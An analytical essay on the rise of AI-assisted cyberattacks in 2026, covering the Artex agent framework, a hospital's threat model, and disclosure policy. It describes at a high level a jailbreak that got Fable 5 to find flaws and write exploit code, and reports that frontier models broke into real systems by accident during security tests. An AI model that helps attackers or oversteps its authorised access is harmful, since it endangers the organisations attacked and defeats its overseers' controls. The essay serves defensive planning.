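For most of 2026, the wave of attacks that officials expected didn't seem to come. In June, the intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI would transform attack and defense within months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on September 22 that software makers had issued patches at record rates since that warning, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on November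 3, when Britain's NCSC published its annual review, that experts still hadn't seen exploitation rise in step with the number of flaws found.

Three weeks later, the NCSC changed its account. In a November 24 post, it described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The rise must therefore have begun while officials were still saying they saw none.

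The NCSC's two positions contradict each other less than they seem to. The November 3 statement was about attacks that exploit software flaws, and logging in with a stolen password doesn't exploit one. Victims also take time to notice a break-in, ask for help and find out what the attackers used. If a clinic loses its records in late September, discovers the loss in October and gets an investigator's findings in November, the attack won't appear in the September statistics until November. The two positions suggest that officials were seeing events about two months late.

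Japan's figures rose earlier and more steeply. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October (about 52 a day), compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (fewer than seven a day). Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. There may have been fewer attacks than reports, because one break-in at a shared supplier can oblige many of its customers to file a report.

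Security companies saw the same change from the victims' side. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) reports that Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, had linked nine disclosed incidents to AI agents by the end of October. Twenty more related incidents became public over the next three weeks. Requests to Wiz's emergency team tripled.

On December 1, CISA reported "numerous" incidents in federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure. A spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). Switzerland, Italy and Germany issued similar alerts (Otto, 2026, *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*).

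The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) followed on December 5. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current official term for AI.) The FBI said the campaigns began in October or earlier and called Artex one example of a broader shift. It named no victims or culprits. Skinner (2026) reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI also announced no arrests.

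### Old weaknesses and cheap models

The agencies describe the rise as more ordinary than the wave of attacks that people had feared since Anthropic announced Mythos in April. The NCSC says that none of the weaknesses it saw attackers exploit were new. CISA found that the AI tools changed the speed of the attacks and the number of victims, but not the attackers' methods or the flaws they targeted. In some Artex intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to controlling a privileged account in under three hours.

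The NCSC attributes the rise largely to freely available agent frameworks (software that lets a model act by itself), combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to models. Amazon found a group that, according to Greig, stole the keys customers use to pay for AI models, then used the models to hunt for more keys.

This evidence fits attackers speeding up known methods much better than it fits them adopting newly revealed ones. If attackers had mainly been using abilities like those of Mythos, investigators should have found many previously unknown flaws and difficult exploits. Instead, they mostly found attackers using forgotten keys, weak logins and unprotected services, which a patient human could have found years ago.

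However, investigators are much more likely to see the old methods, because attackers use zero-days sparingly while the agent frameworks generate a lot of conspicuous activity. Some attackers did know of unpublished flaws that autumn. Moses, a security chief at Amazon, reports an attempt on October 17 to exploit two flaws that became public four days later. Amazon recorded it only because the attacker tried the exploit on a decoy, a machine set up to attract attacks. It is unknown whether AI helped find those flaws.

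Attackers also did well without the strongest models. The FBI found that the attacker-controlled Artex installations it examined mostly ran models from DeepSeek's Flash family. These models were capable and fairly cheap, and they didn't visibly resist requests framed as security tests. One of them, V4.1-Flash, beat Kimi K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's exploit test. The FBI doesn't specify which Flash versions the attackers used, so some may have had an older, less capable one.

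Even strong models often succeed by simple means. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems by accident during security tests. In most of these cases, Martin reports, they used basic methods such as trying exposed passwords and keys. A cheaper model could probably have done the same.

A hypothetical example shows why the gang might prefer the cheaper model. Suppose 500 of the 5,000 dental clinics have poorly secured logins and the other 4,500 are reasonably secure. The cheaper model gets into 80% of the poorly secured clinics and none of the others, while the stronger model gets into 95% and 2%, respectively.

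| | Cheap model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one attempt | $1 | $40 |
| Cost of trying all 5,000 clinics | $5,000 | $200,000 |
| Careless clinics broken into | 400 | 475 |
| Other clinics broken into | 0 | 90 |
| Cost per break-in | $12.50 | $354 |

The strong model's 165 additional victims cost $195,000, or almost $1,200 each. That might still be worthwhile if every victim paid a large ransom, but a gang with only enough members to handle a hundred victims already has four times that many. The calculation is different for a spy who needs one particular patient's records from a well-run clinic, because the cheap model would never succeed there, however often the spy ran it.

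### Why some attackers start sooner

In the case table, state-backed groups used Claude Code within months of its release and, if Microsoft is right about ConnectWise, did the same with Artex. It would be reasonable to expect states to adopt clumsy new tools late, since one mistake can expose years of work. One reason they didn't wait is probably that they have programmers who can adapt a new tool at once. Using a tool that many others use may also hide them. McCarthy and Ramati warn that Artex activity comes from many unrelated operators, so finding its traces in a network doesn't identify who was there.

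Criminals adopt a tool when it makes money, even if it is unreliable. In the decision rule p × s × V > C, the news about Mythos could raise only p, the estimated chance that an attack is possible. A free framework like Artex raises s, the attacker's own chance of success, and lowers C, the cost. That would explain why Artex attracted attackers so quickly when months of alarming headlines had had no visible effect on the number of attacks.

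People with little skill stand to gain the most from packaging. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, said that smaller models might match Mythos but needed more technical skill, careful instructions and better tools (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*). Three or four months later, Artex supplied a good part of what he said they needed. The FBI now believes that Artex lets people with minimal expertise run complex operations against several targets at once.

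The attackers in the FortiGate case had no such package. AWS found that the AI gave them correct commands, but they couldn't adapt when a network differed from the plan, fix a failed exploit or write their own. When they met a well-protected network, they moved on to an easier one. For this kind of attacker, s is high against a poorly protected clinic and close to zero against a well-protected one.

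Unsupervised agents are also better suited to attack than to defense. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, points out that an attacker's program gets a clear signal of success, because the exploit either works or doesn't. It can therefore fail, adjust and try again without a person watching. A defensive agent may not get such a signal, and it works on live systems. If it blocks the wrong connection, it can shut down the organization it is meant to protect, such as a clinic.

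A wave of attacks can come long after the first attack. Criminals were extorting organizations with Claude Code by the summer of 2025, but the NCSC dates the marked rise in attacks to September 2026, more than a year later. A bank that expects the most capable attackers should plan for the shorter delay before the first attack. Most dental clinics are at greater risk later, when thousands of people start attacking everything they can reach. Nobody yet knows how long such a wave usually takes to arrive, since there has been only one.

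### Why the delay is hard to measure

Most of what investigators know about how attackers use AI comes from attackers who were careless. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study by the security research group Cisco Talos, draws on records of conversations with AI models that attackers had left on computers. AWS understood the FortiGate campaign so well because the attackers had stored their plans, tools and victims' data where anyone could read them. Artex originally made its control page visible to the whole internet, and many operators never changed that. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private machine and deletes the records leaves investigators much less to study.

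The evidence could get worse if attackers continue moving to open-weight models. Anthropic discovered the 2025 espionage campaign because it could see how customers used its model, but a company can't see how people use a model they have downloaded. Reports from AI companies could therefore show misuse falling while it rises.

**Late discovery.** Four weeks passed between the first signs of the attack on the European Commission and its public confirmation, and about two months for the 2025 espionage campaign. The Commission's spokesperson explained that publicizing defensive measures could make them less effective. That is a sensible reason for silence, but it leaves everyone else with outdated information. Small uncertainties about dates also matter when the lag is so short. Attackers took up to two months to misuse Artex if it came out in July, but no more than a few weeks if it came out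 in August.

**Sellers' interests.** Wiz, Google, Amazon and Check Point all sell protection from the attacks they describe. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) announces a new threat report and a Google product that defends against the threat. The findings may still be accurate, since these companies see more attacks than anyone else and government agencies describe the same pattern. But a company has little reason to report that its customers faced no more danger than last year, so the published cases probably overstate how widespread the change is. Wiz's threefold increase in requests may also partly reflect new customers or more worried ones.

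Better detection can raise the count of AI-assisted attacks, because investigators who know what to look for recognize attacks they would previously have classified as something else. Artex attacks are easy to recognize because the tool often labels its own activity, sometimes with the word "artex". Suppose AI assists 1,000 attacks every month and investigators at first recognize 5% of them, or 50. If they recognize 40% after the first alerts, the monthly count rises eightfold to 400, even though the number of attacks hasn't changed.

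Japan's breach reports are more useful on this point. Organizations there must report unauthorized access whether or not they suspect AI, so better recognition of AI can't have produced the increase in reported breaches. However, the reports don't show how many of the additional breaches involved AI.

The number of Artex installations is also an imprecise measure of how many attackers use the tool. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers identified 8,427 exposed control pages, about 90% of which first appeared after the developer removed Artex from GitHub in October. The removal did not stop the tool from spreading. But the researchers counted internet addresses, and one operator can use several. Some pages belong to security testers or curious people who never attacked anyone.

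**Wrong guesses about the cause.** After the first alerts, people were quick to suspect AI attacks. Skinner reports that officials attributed most of the November outages at Microsoft and several US agencies to technical faults, although the Department of Agriculture did have a security incident. A count of AI attacks based on headlines would have included all of these outages.

There is no comparison group for measuring Artex's effect. A drug trial compares patients who get the drug with similar patients who don't, but nobody can observe the autumn of 2026 without Artex. Several other things changed within weeks of its release: Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and software makers issued record numbers of patches, each of which gave attackers a hint about the flaw it fixed. Any of these could have contributed to the rise, and so could ordinary crime unrelated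 to AI.

### Separating knowledge from possession

Knowing that a model like Mythos existed could in principle have led to attacks before anyone outside the approved organizations had one. The twenty weeks between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights are the best available test of the effect of that knowledge alone.

| Period | If knowledge drives attacks | If possession drives attacks |
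|---|---|---|
| April to late August 2026 | More attempts with older models; more money offered for scaffolds and access | Little change |
| After a comparable open-weight model appears | Little further change | A jump, mainly among attackers who run that model |

Evidence from the first period slightly favors the view that attacks increase when attackers have a new capability, rather than when they only know about it. VulnCheck's count of newly exploited flaws grew only modestly in the first half of the year, and by late September attacks had not visibly risen to match the patches. But officials were about two months behind events, so they could have missed an increase in August.

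The second period doesn't give a clear answer either. Attacks did increase after August, but the FBI found mostly DeepSeek's cheap models on the attackers' machines, and the methods were old. The new element seems to have been a convenient scaffold. Publicity around Artex may also have helped. An attacker who read in October that criminals were using a free tool to rob banks learned that it worked and what to search for, and could find a copy the same day. The news, the copies, or both could explain the thousands of control pages that appeared after the removal.

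The disclosure of November 2025 raises the same difficulty. It made public that Claude Code could run most of a break-in, and by the following spring Check Point was describing several criminal groups that used it that way. These groups may have been imitating the spies, but they could also have worked it out themselves, as the extortionist of August 2025 had done without any such news.

The stages are easier to separate in an older case that Nolan recalls. In August 2016, a group called the Shadow Brokers announced that it had hacking tools that most experts attribute to the US National Security Agency. In March 2017, Microsoft patched a Windows flaw that one of the tools exploited. The group published that tool in April, and four weeks later the WannaCry ransomware used it to lock computers around the world, including many in British hospitals.

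| What attackers had | From | Time until the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Existence: news that the agency's tools had leaked | August 2016 | 7 months |
| Location: Microsoft's patch | March 2017 | 1 month |
| Method: the working exploit | April 2017 | 4 weeks until WannaCry |

Attackers carried out no comparable attack with this flaw during the seven months when they knew only about the leak, or during the month when they also had the patch. Once they had the finished exploit, they needed four weeks. A single case isn't conclusive, and nobody could tell from the 2016 announcement which flaw to look for. With an AI model, attackers might also have turned the patch into an exploit within days.

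AI developers could provide better evidence than further anecdotes by publishing how many accounts they closed for hacking each week, including the weeks before and after a major announcement. A jump in hacking attempts with old models right after April 7 would suggest that the news itself had an effect. Data from Amazon's decoys would be just as useful if some had run unchanged since before April, because decoys record attacks even when no victim notices them. Amazon has published decoy observations of Artex only for October 3 to November 5, which is too late to show how the attacks began.

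For every break-in, investigators would also need to record the date of the attacker's first activity, the model and its version, the scaffold, and whether the attacker used a known flaw, an unknown one or a stolen password. They should examine a random sample that includes break-ins without any sign of AI, because otherwise they will keep learning mainly about attackers who leave such signs.

With such records, one kind of attack can serve as the comparison group for another. Suppose that attacks with stolen passwords, for which older models are good enough, rise from 100 a month to 200 after a powerful open-weight model comes out. Over the same months, attacks that need a difficult new exploit rise from 20 to 60. If the second kind had only followed the general trend, it would have doubled to 40. The other 20 a month are a rough estimate of what having the new model added:

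```
60 − 20 × (200 / 100) = 20
```

The same subtraction for the months between the announcement and the release of the weights would estimate the effect of knowing about the new capability. This works only if nothing else affected one kind of attack more than the other. A free framework like Artex would distort the estimate because it helps mostly with the simple kind. Researchers could reduce this distortion by comparing only attackers who used the same framework with different models, since Artex lets its operators choose the model.

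## How defenders revise their threat models

Defenders have to decide now which of their beliefs about attackers are out of date, even though researchers haven't yet separated the effects of news, models and tools.

A hypothetical but ordinary regional hospital in Britain has an online booking page, a laboratory system from a small supplier, a scanner whose operating system no longer gets updates, and a computer that controls the refrigerators for blood and vaccines. Its threat model dates from January 2026, when the security manager assumed that criminals would send phishing messages or use published exploits, that foreign states had no interest in the hospital, and that installing patches within three weeks was fast enough. In December, the manager reviews the threat model.

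### What the hospital has to change

| Attacker | January's assumption | What the manager writes in December |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled individual | Gives up at the first obstacle | Can run a free framework such as Artex against weak logins all night |
| Organized criminals | Use published exploits, weeks after the patch | Can build an exploit from a patch in days or less, and search little-known software with an open-weight model |
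| State | Not interested | Could probably get in already; can now attack more targets with the same staff |

The assumption about states was doubtful even in January. Computer Weekly reports that Britain's NCSC handled 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers from January to May 2026, and that three-quarters of attacks on such infrastructure over the past year came from hostile states. Critical infrastructure includes electricity, water and finance as well as hospitals, so the figures don't show how often states attack hospitals.

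The manager had also trusted the laboratory system because nobody had reported a flaw in it for ten years, but perhaps nobody had looked for one. Only 40 hospitals use the system, and few gangs would have paid an expert to spend weeks searching it. Provos's scaffold can investigate a program for $30 to $150, so 40 hospitals are now enough to make the search worthwhile. A gang still needs a copy of the program, which it can't simply download, so the system's obscurity offers some protection, but much less than before.

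Three weeks is now too long to wait before patching the booking page. In late October, governments and companies rushed to update PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, after AI-assisted research found two critical flaws. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) explains that the flaws could in theory let a stranger control a web server without a password. Attackers can also use the fix itself to work out an attack, as Epoch AI's Firefox experiment showed.

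The third failure is easier to overlook. The hospital's technicians read the security logs every Monday, which made sense when intruders spent weeks exploring a network. In some Artex attacks, the intruders controlled a privileged account within three hours, so the hospital needs an alarm that alerts someone immediately, even at night.

Other assumptions still hold. Criminals still want money, they still can't reach offline backups, and a second login check still stops most attackers who have only a password. According to Martin, the NCSC said in November that AI was leaving less room for error but not making established practices obsolete.

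The manager should be less sure that good basic security keeps AI out altogether. Woodward and Rogoyski wrote in August that AI did not yet get attackers into organizations with sound basic security. Since then, two OpenAI models have solved AISI's hardest range, which had no planted way in. That network had no human defenders, so the result doesn't refute the claim, but the manager should check the claim again within months.

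The old document also left out suppliers. The NCSC has said that a ransomware attack on Synnovis, a supplier to Britain's National Health Service, significantly affected the public. The manager can't patch a supplier's computers, but can find out how the hospital would test blood if its laboratory supplier were offline for a month.

### How official forecasts changed

British officials had been predicting some of this for over a year. In 2025 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that AI would "almost certainly" make parts of a break-in more effective and efficient. Tech Monitor reports that the NCSC also expected the already short time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation to shrink further by 2027.

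According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the NCSC reported on March 30, 2026, that the best public models were noisy and fairly easy to detect. They could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company for about £65, but none could finish it. That reassuring finding became outdated eight days later, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which could finish such an attack.

The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries, issued the joint warning of June 22. The NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) expects AI to transform attack and defense and says, "The timeline is not years, it is months." It also warns that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated in months.

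The agencies recommended five actions: reduce connections to the internet, patch faster, replace unsupported systems, tighten access, and rehearse for a break-in. They said these actions were not new but had become more urgent.

The NCSC made its next forecasts in November. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) reports that the NCSC considered a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure using AI-powered malware "highly likely" by 2028. The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) separately assesses threats over the same period, using classified intelligence and industry, academic and public sources.

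In its formal assessments, the NCSC uses a standard British scale that assigns a range of percentages to each expression of likelihood. The table uses that scale where the wording allows.

| Forecast | Made in | Period | Stated likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes parts of break-ins more effective | 2025 | To 2027 | "Almost certainly" (about 95% or more) |
| Attackers use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale | June 2026 | By 2028 | "Likely" (55–75%) |
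| AI transforms attack and defense | June 2026 | "Months" | None given |
| Ransomware attack with AI-powered software on Britain's critical infrastructure | November 2026 | By 2028 | "Highly likely" (80–90%) |
| Unprecedented rise in incidents | November 2026 | "Coming months" | "Real prospect" (not on the scale) |

The Five Eyes forecast is hard to check because it doesn't define what counts as a transformation. In September, Martin wrote that the nature of the transformation remained unclear. Five months after the warning, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. This fits the forecast's timescale of "months", but so would many other outcomes.

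Nor can the manager copy the 80–90% into the hospital's threat model, because that is the chance of at least one such attack somewhere in the country. Suppose Britain has 1,000 organizations of this kind, all equally and independently at risk. If the chance that at least one is hit is 85%, each organization's own chance x follows from

```
1 − (1 − x)^1000 = 0.85,   so   x ≈ 0.19%
```

That is about one in 530. The hospital's total risk is higher because most attackers don't need AI-powered malware. But an event that is almost certain in a national forecast can still be unlikely at any one hospital.

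The NCSC published its most demanding advice on December 1, after AISI's result. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the agency called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and wanted organizations to expose less to the internet and install patches within hours.

Martin reports that the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the G20 countries, voiced concerns similar to those of the Five Eyes. Banks depend on shared payment systems, so a successful attack on one institution can stop payments at others. The Board can't order a bank to patch anything, so national regulators have to turn its concern into rules.

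### Whether repairs fit into the preparation window

Anthropic keeps a flaw confidential for up to 135 days (90 plus 45), or about four and a half months, after it tells the software's makers. Open-weight models have been four to seven months behind closed ones on cybersecurity tests, so if a repair takes the full 135 days, a four-month lag could end before any hospital installs it.

The dates of 2026 show how little time could remain. The weights of GLM-5.3 came out 143 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, and those of Kimi K3.1 Pro about 210 days after it. The time left for installation is

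```
diffusion lag − days until someone finds the flaw − days until the fix is ready
```

The table applies this to three invented flaws, counting from April 7.

| Flaw | Fix ready | Days left before GLM-5.3 | Days left before Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser: found at once, fixed in two weeks | Day 14 | 129 | 196 |
| Laboratory system: found at once, fixed in 135 days | Day 135 | 8 | 75 |
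| Laboratory system: found on June 7, fixed in 135 days | Day 196 | None; 53 days late | 14 |

The browser updates itself overnight, so its users are safe with months to spare. If the hospital needs 60 days to test and install a new version of the laboratory system, it finishes in time only in the second case, and only if attackers need a model as good as K3.1 Pro. Many software makers fix flaws well within the limit, but these are often large companies with security teams, while the hospital's small supplier may have four programmers.

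The number of patches makes this worse. Martin reports that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux project fixed more than a thousand in one month. Suppose the hospital receives 60 patches a month and its technicians can test 40. After six months, the backlog is 120 patches, so a new one waits three months to be tested.

The manager could install some patches without testing them. Say an untested patch has a 5% chance of stopping the booking page for half a day. Waiting two weeks for a test leaves a chance q that attackers use the flaw first and shut the page down for 20 days. Immediate installation is better if

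```
q × 20 days > 5% × 0.5 days,   so   q > 0.125%
```

A one in 800 chance of an attack in those two weeks is enough to justify skipping the test. The risk may well be higher for a page that any stranger can reach. The case for testing is stronger for a pump that delivers medicine, because a faulty update could hurt a patient and few attackers can reach the pump. The manager therefore has a reason to patch the booking page within hours and keep testing updates for medical equipment.

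The old scanner won't be patched no matter how long attackers take to use a new capability, because nobody will write a fix. But the technicians can move it to a separate part of the network in a weekend, without knowing when the next open-weight model is coming out.

### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

Even if AI finds flaws quickly, David Chismon of the NCSC doubts that defenders such as the hospital can let it make repairs as freely as attackers can use it. His concerns include the lack of a clear signal of success and the question of responsibility. On responsibility, he cites security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers face technical problems while defenders face political ones.

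A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, but a failed defensive action can cut off remote access for a whole organization, so a person has to weigh the action and answer for it. Chismon adds that some board members would see little difference between an attack and a botched defense that causes the same outage.

He suggests starting with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarize threat reports for human analysts. For riskier uses, the NCSC asks how far an action reaches, how much harm it could do, how critical the system is, how predictable the result is and whether someone can undo it. An AI agent that disconnects one office laptop at night passes most of these tests, but one that disconnects the intensive care unit doesn't, even if it has correctly detected an intruder.

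In its post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic argues that when researchers find flaws and disclose them responsibly, defenders gain more in the long run from learning what to fix than attackers gain from the reports. It adds that the US government has long taken the same position.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to because they concern different work. Anthropic is referring to finding and repairing flaws in code, which a company can do on a test machine, while Chismon is referring to acting on live systems. The NCSC itself sees large possible gains from AI. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* presents joint work with the NCSC on how AI could improve defense, including by making systems harder to attack and threats easier to detect.

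The disagreement is mainly about whether repairs reach the machines in time. Anthropic's argument depends on this, so it works well for the hospital's browsers but badly for its laboratory system, where updates have to wait for the supplier, the technicians and a free evening. Chismon's argument depends on a person remaining responsible for each risky action. If AI could test an update reliably and undo it within seconds, one person could approve hundreds of updates, and the attackers' advantage would shrink. But he says the problem of making autonomous defense safe enough is still unsolved.

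The share of machines still running the flawed version when attackers first exploit a flaw would help to settle whether faster discovery is helping defenders. A fall from year to year would mean that it is, while a rise would mean that AI is finding flaws faster than people can install the repairs.

### The June export controls and the missing baseline

Threat models need a baseline of what attackers can do without the new capability. Suppose attackers with existing tools have a 10% chance of breaking into a hospital within a year, and a new AI model raises this to 12%. The AI model adds only two percentage points to the risk, even though a headline that it can break into hospitals would be true.

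The US government and Anthropic disagreed about this in June 2026. On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same model: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer and was for approved defenders. Three days later, the government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either version, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by switching both off for everyone.

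In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the order gave no details of the security concern. As the company understood it, officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit the flaw.

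Anthropic then tested other models as a baseline. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all less capable, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. On this evidence, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't get elsewhere.

The comparison came from the company whose product was offline, and it covered only the flaws in Amazon's report. It couldn't rule out that a similar technique would expose something more dangerous. It also wouldn't have addressed the worry, reported by Semafor, that a group linked to China had used Mythos. Without a public explanation from the government, outsiders can't tell how much each concern mattered.

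The government allowed some American organizations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. By then, Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company said government testers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Bove (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the work as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests, but in that description he didn't address how dangerous the jailbreak had been.

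*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* says the dispute arose because there was no shared way to measure how much the jailbreak added to what other public models could do. CNAS (2026), a research organization in Washington, recommended that the government set up a regular process to collect reports of jailbreaks, assess their severity and choose a proportionate response.

### A scale for severity

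After the controls ended, Anthropic published a draft of such a measure, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score four things:

| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have? |
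| Breadth | On how many kinds of task or target does it work? |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill does it take to turn it into an attack? |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? |

The sum of the scores determines a provisional level. Assessors may raise that level, for example if the model has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop there and assign level 0.

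Anthropic illustrates the moving baseline with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw just before then would have scored high because, in the example, no other tool could find it, but a model that finds it today scores zero because every security scanner can detect it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) makes a similar point about developers' danger thresholds, noting that a capability that is advanced today may later become ordinary defensive practice.

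The scale helps a developer or government decide whether a jailbreak deserves an emergency response, but it would mislead the hospital's manager as a measure of danger. If the old scanner still contains Log4Shell, an attacker can use the flaw even though a jailbreak that finds it scores zero. When an open-weight model catches up with a restricted one, everyone has the capability, so the score for a jailbreak of the restricted model falls while the hospital's risk rises.

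Resetting the baseline with each release can also hide gradual change. Suppose each new model makes a successful break-in 10% more likely than the previous one did. No single release looks alarming, but after ten releases the likelihood is 2.6 times as high (1.1^10). The manager should compare each new model both with last month's tools and with those of January 2026, when the hospital wrote its threat model.

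### What overreaction costs

Overreacting also harms people. The export controls kept Fable 5 from its users for more than two weeks, and the new filter flagged harmless programming requests more often. Similarly, a hospital that closes its booking page after every alarming headline forces its patients to book by phone.

More often, the cost is money that could have paid for basic security. In an example with invented figures, the manager has £300,000, enough to halve one of three risks for a year, and a break-in costs the hospital £10 million.

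| Way in | Chance per year in January | Chance per year in December | Expected saving from halving December's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen password | 6% | 12% | £600,000 |
| Known flaw without a patch | 4% | 8% | £400,000 |
| Unknown flaw | 0.5% | 2% | £100,000 |

The risk from unknown flaws has quadrupled, growing faster than any other, but it is still the smallest. Spending the money on better logins would save twice the amount spent, while spending it on defending against unknown flaws would save only a third. The ranking would change for an organization that already has excellent logins and installs patches promptly, such as a drug company with secrets that a state wants.

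Repeated warnings can also wear people out. In a 2025 interview with Computer Weekly, Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, recalled a lot of hype about ever more cyber catastrophes, but acknowledged that such warnings make people take notice, especially in big businesses. A hospital board that approves emergency money in April and sees no attack by September may refuse the next request just before attacks increase.

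Chismon warns that organizations "cannot risk just waiting for agentic defence" and should keep improving their security by traditional means. For the hospital, that means a second login check, offline backups and a separate network for the scanner, which all help against attackers with or without AI.

The manager can tie more expensive measures to events agreed with the board in advance. For example, the hospital could plan a £5 million network replacement now but sign the contract only when an open-weight model solves a range as hard as Zero Energy. At the usual lag, that could happen by early April 2027. But if the replacement takes a year, the board should choose an earlier trigger, because attackers would otherwise have access to such a model before the new network was ready.

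## What to disclose, to whom and when

The hospital's trigger works only if somebody publishes what the newest open-weight models can do, and criminals can read the same report. Similarly, anyone who discovers a dangerous capability, or a weakness that an AI model has found, can't warn every hospital without also informing the gang.

### Whom a publication helps

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) offer a way to think about whether publishing a finding that people could misuse leads to more harm or less. They wrote after a dispute over GPT-2, a language model whose full version OpenAI held back in 2019 because it feared large amounts of fake news and fake reviews.

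How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. It doesn't help a state that already has the finding or a beginner who can't follow it. It helps most in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", where attackers are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it.

Suppose a researcher publishes a technical description of the flaw in the clinics' booking program. With invented figures, the zone looks like this:

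| Attacker | Can use the description | Share of those who would have found the flaw anyway | Publication makes the difference for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled individuals | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| Organized criminals | 60% | 20% | 48% |
| States | 95% | 90% | 9.5% |

If the researcher adds a finished exploit that 70% of beginners can run, the figure in the first row rises from 2% to 70%. What to publish can therefore matter as much as whether to publish. Shevlane and Dafoe make the same point about AI research. A scientific insight mostly helps strong groups that had nearly reached it themselves, code helps weaker groups, and a model's weights help those who can't afford to train their own.

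Defenders, like attackers, may already know what is disclosed or be unable to act on it. How much disclosure helps them also depends on how many more people will work on a fix, whether a good fix exists, and how hard it is to get the fix to everyone who needs it.

By these standards, disclosure is easiest to justify for software flaws, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, many machines install it automatically, and attackers might have found the flaw anyway. It is harder to justify for locks. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system by hand. Disclosure is hardest to justify for nuclear research, because the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

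Shevlane and Dafoe suspected that AI research was often closer to locks than to software, since misuse of AI tends to exploit social habits such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. They tentatively concluded that publishing would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases. Mythos attacks software, where they viewed disclosure more favorably, but that view assumes quick patches. If the hospital's laboratory supplier takes 135 days to write a patch and the hospital takes 60 more to install it, attackers who learn of the flaw could use it for months, much as they could use a master key until the locks were changed.

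They also reject a popular excuse for publishing, that somebody else soon will. If every researcher reasoned this way, everything would be published. They suggest researchers instead ask which decision they want the whole field to make. That is good advice for a field that can agree on a rule, but less useful to a company whose rivals release comparable open-weight models within four to seven months whatever it decides.

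### From silence to full publication

Keeping a discovery secret gives attackers no help unless it leaks or someone else makes it too. An attacker who makes the same discovery can use it for years, because no patch is coming. If the hacking tools that the Shadow Brokers released in 2017 came from the NSA, the agency's silence left Windows users exposed to one of them until Microsoft released a patch that March.

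A private warning goes only to the people who can fix the problem. Outsiders learn nothing unless a recipient talks, is careless or has a spy on the staff. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak among n recipients is

```
1 − 0.99^n
```

The chance of a leak is 1% when warning a single software maker and about 40% when warning 50 organizations. So a discoverer can probably keep a warning to one company secret, but not a warning to a whole industry.

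Attackers learn from a public claim without details that there is something to find, and careless wording can also hint at where it is. Defenders learn that they should act, but not what to do. Such a claim works best when the right response is the same whatever the details are.

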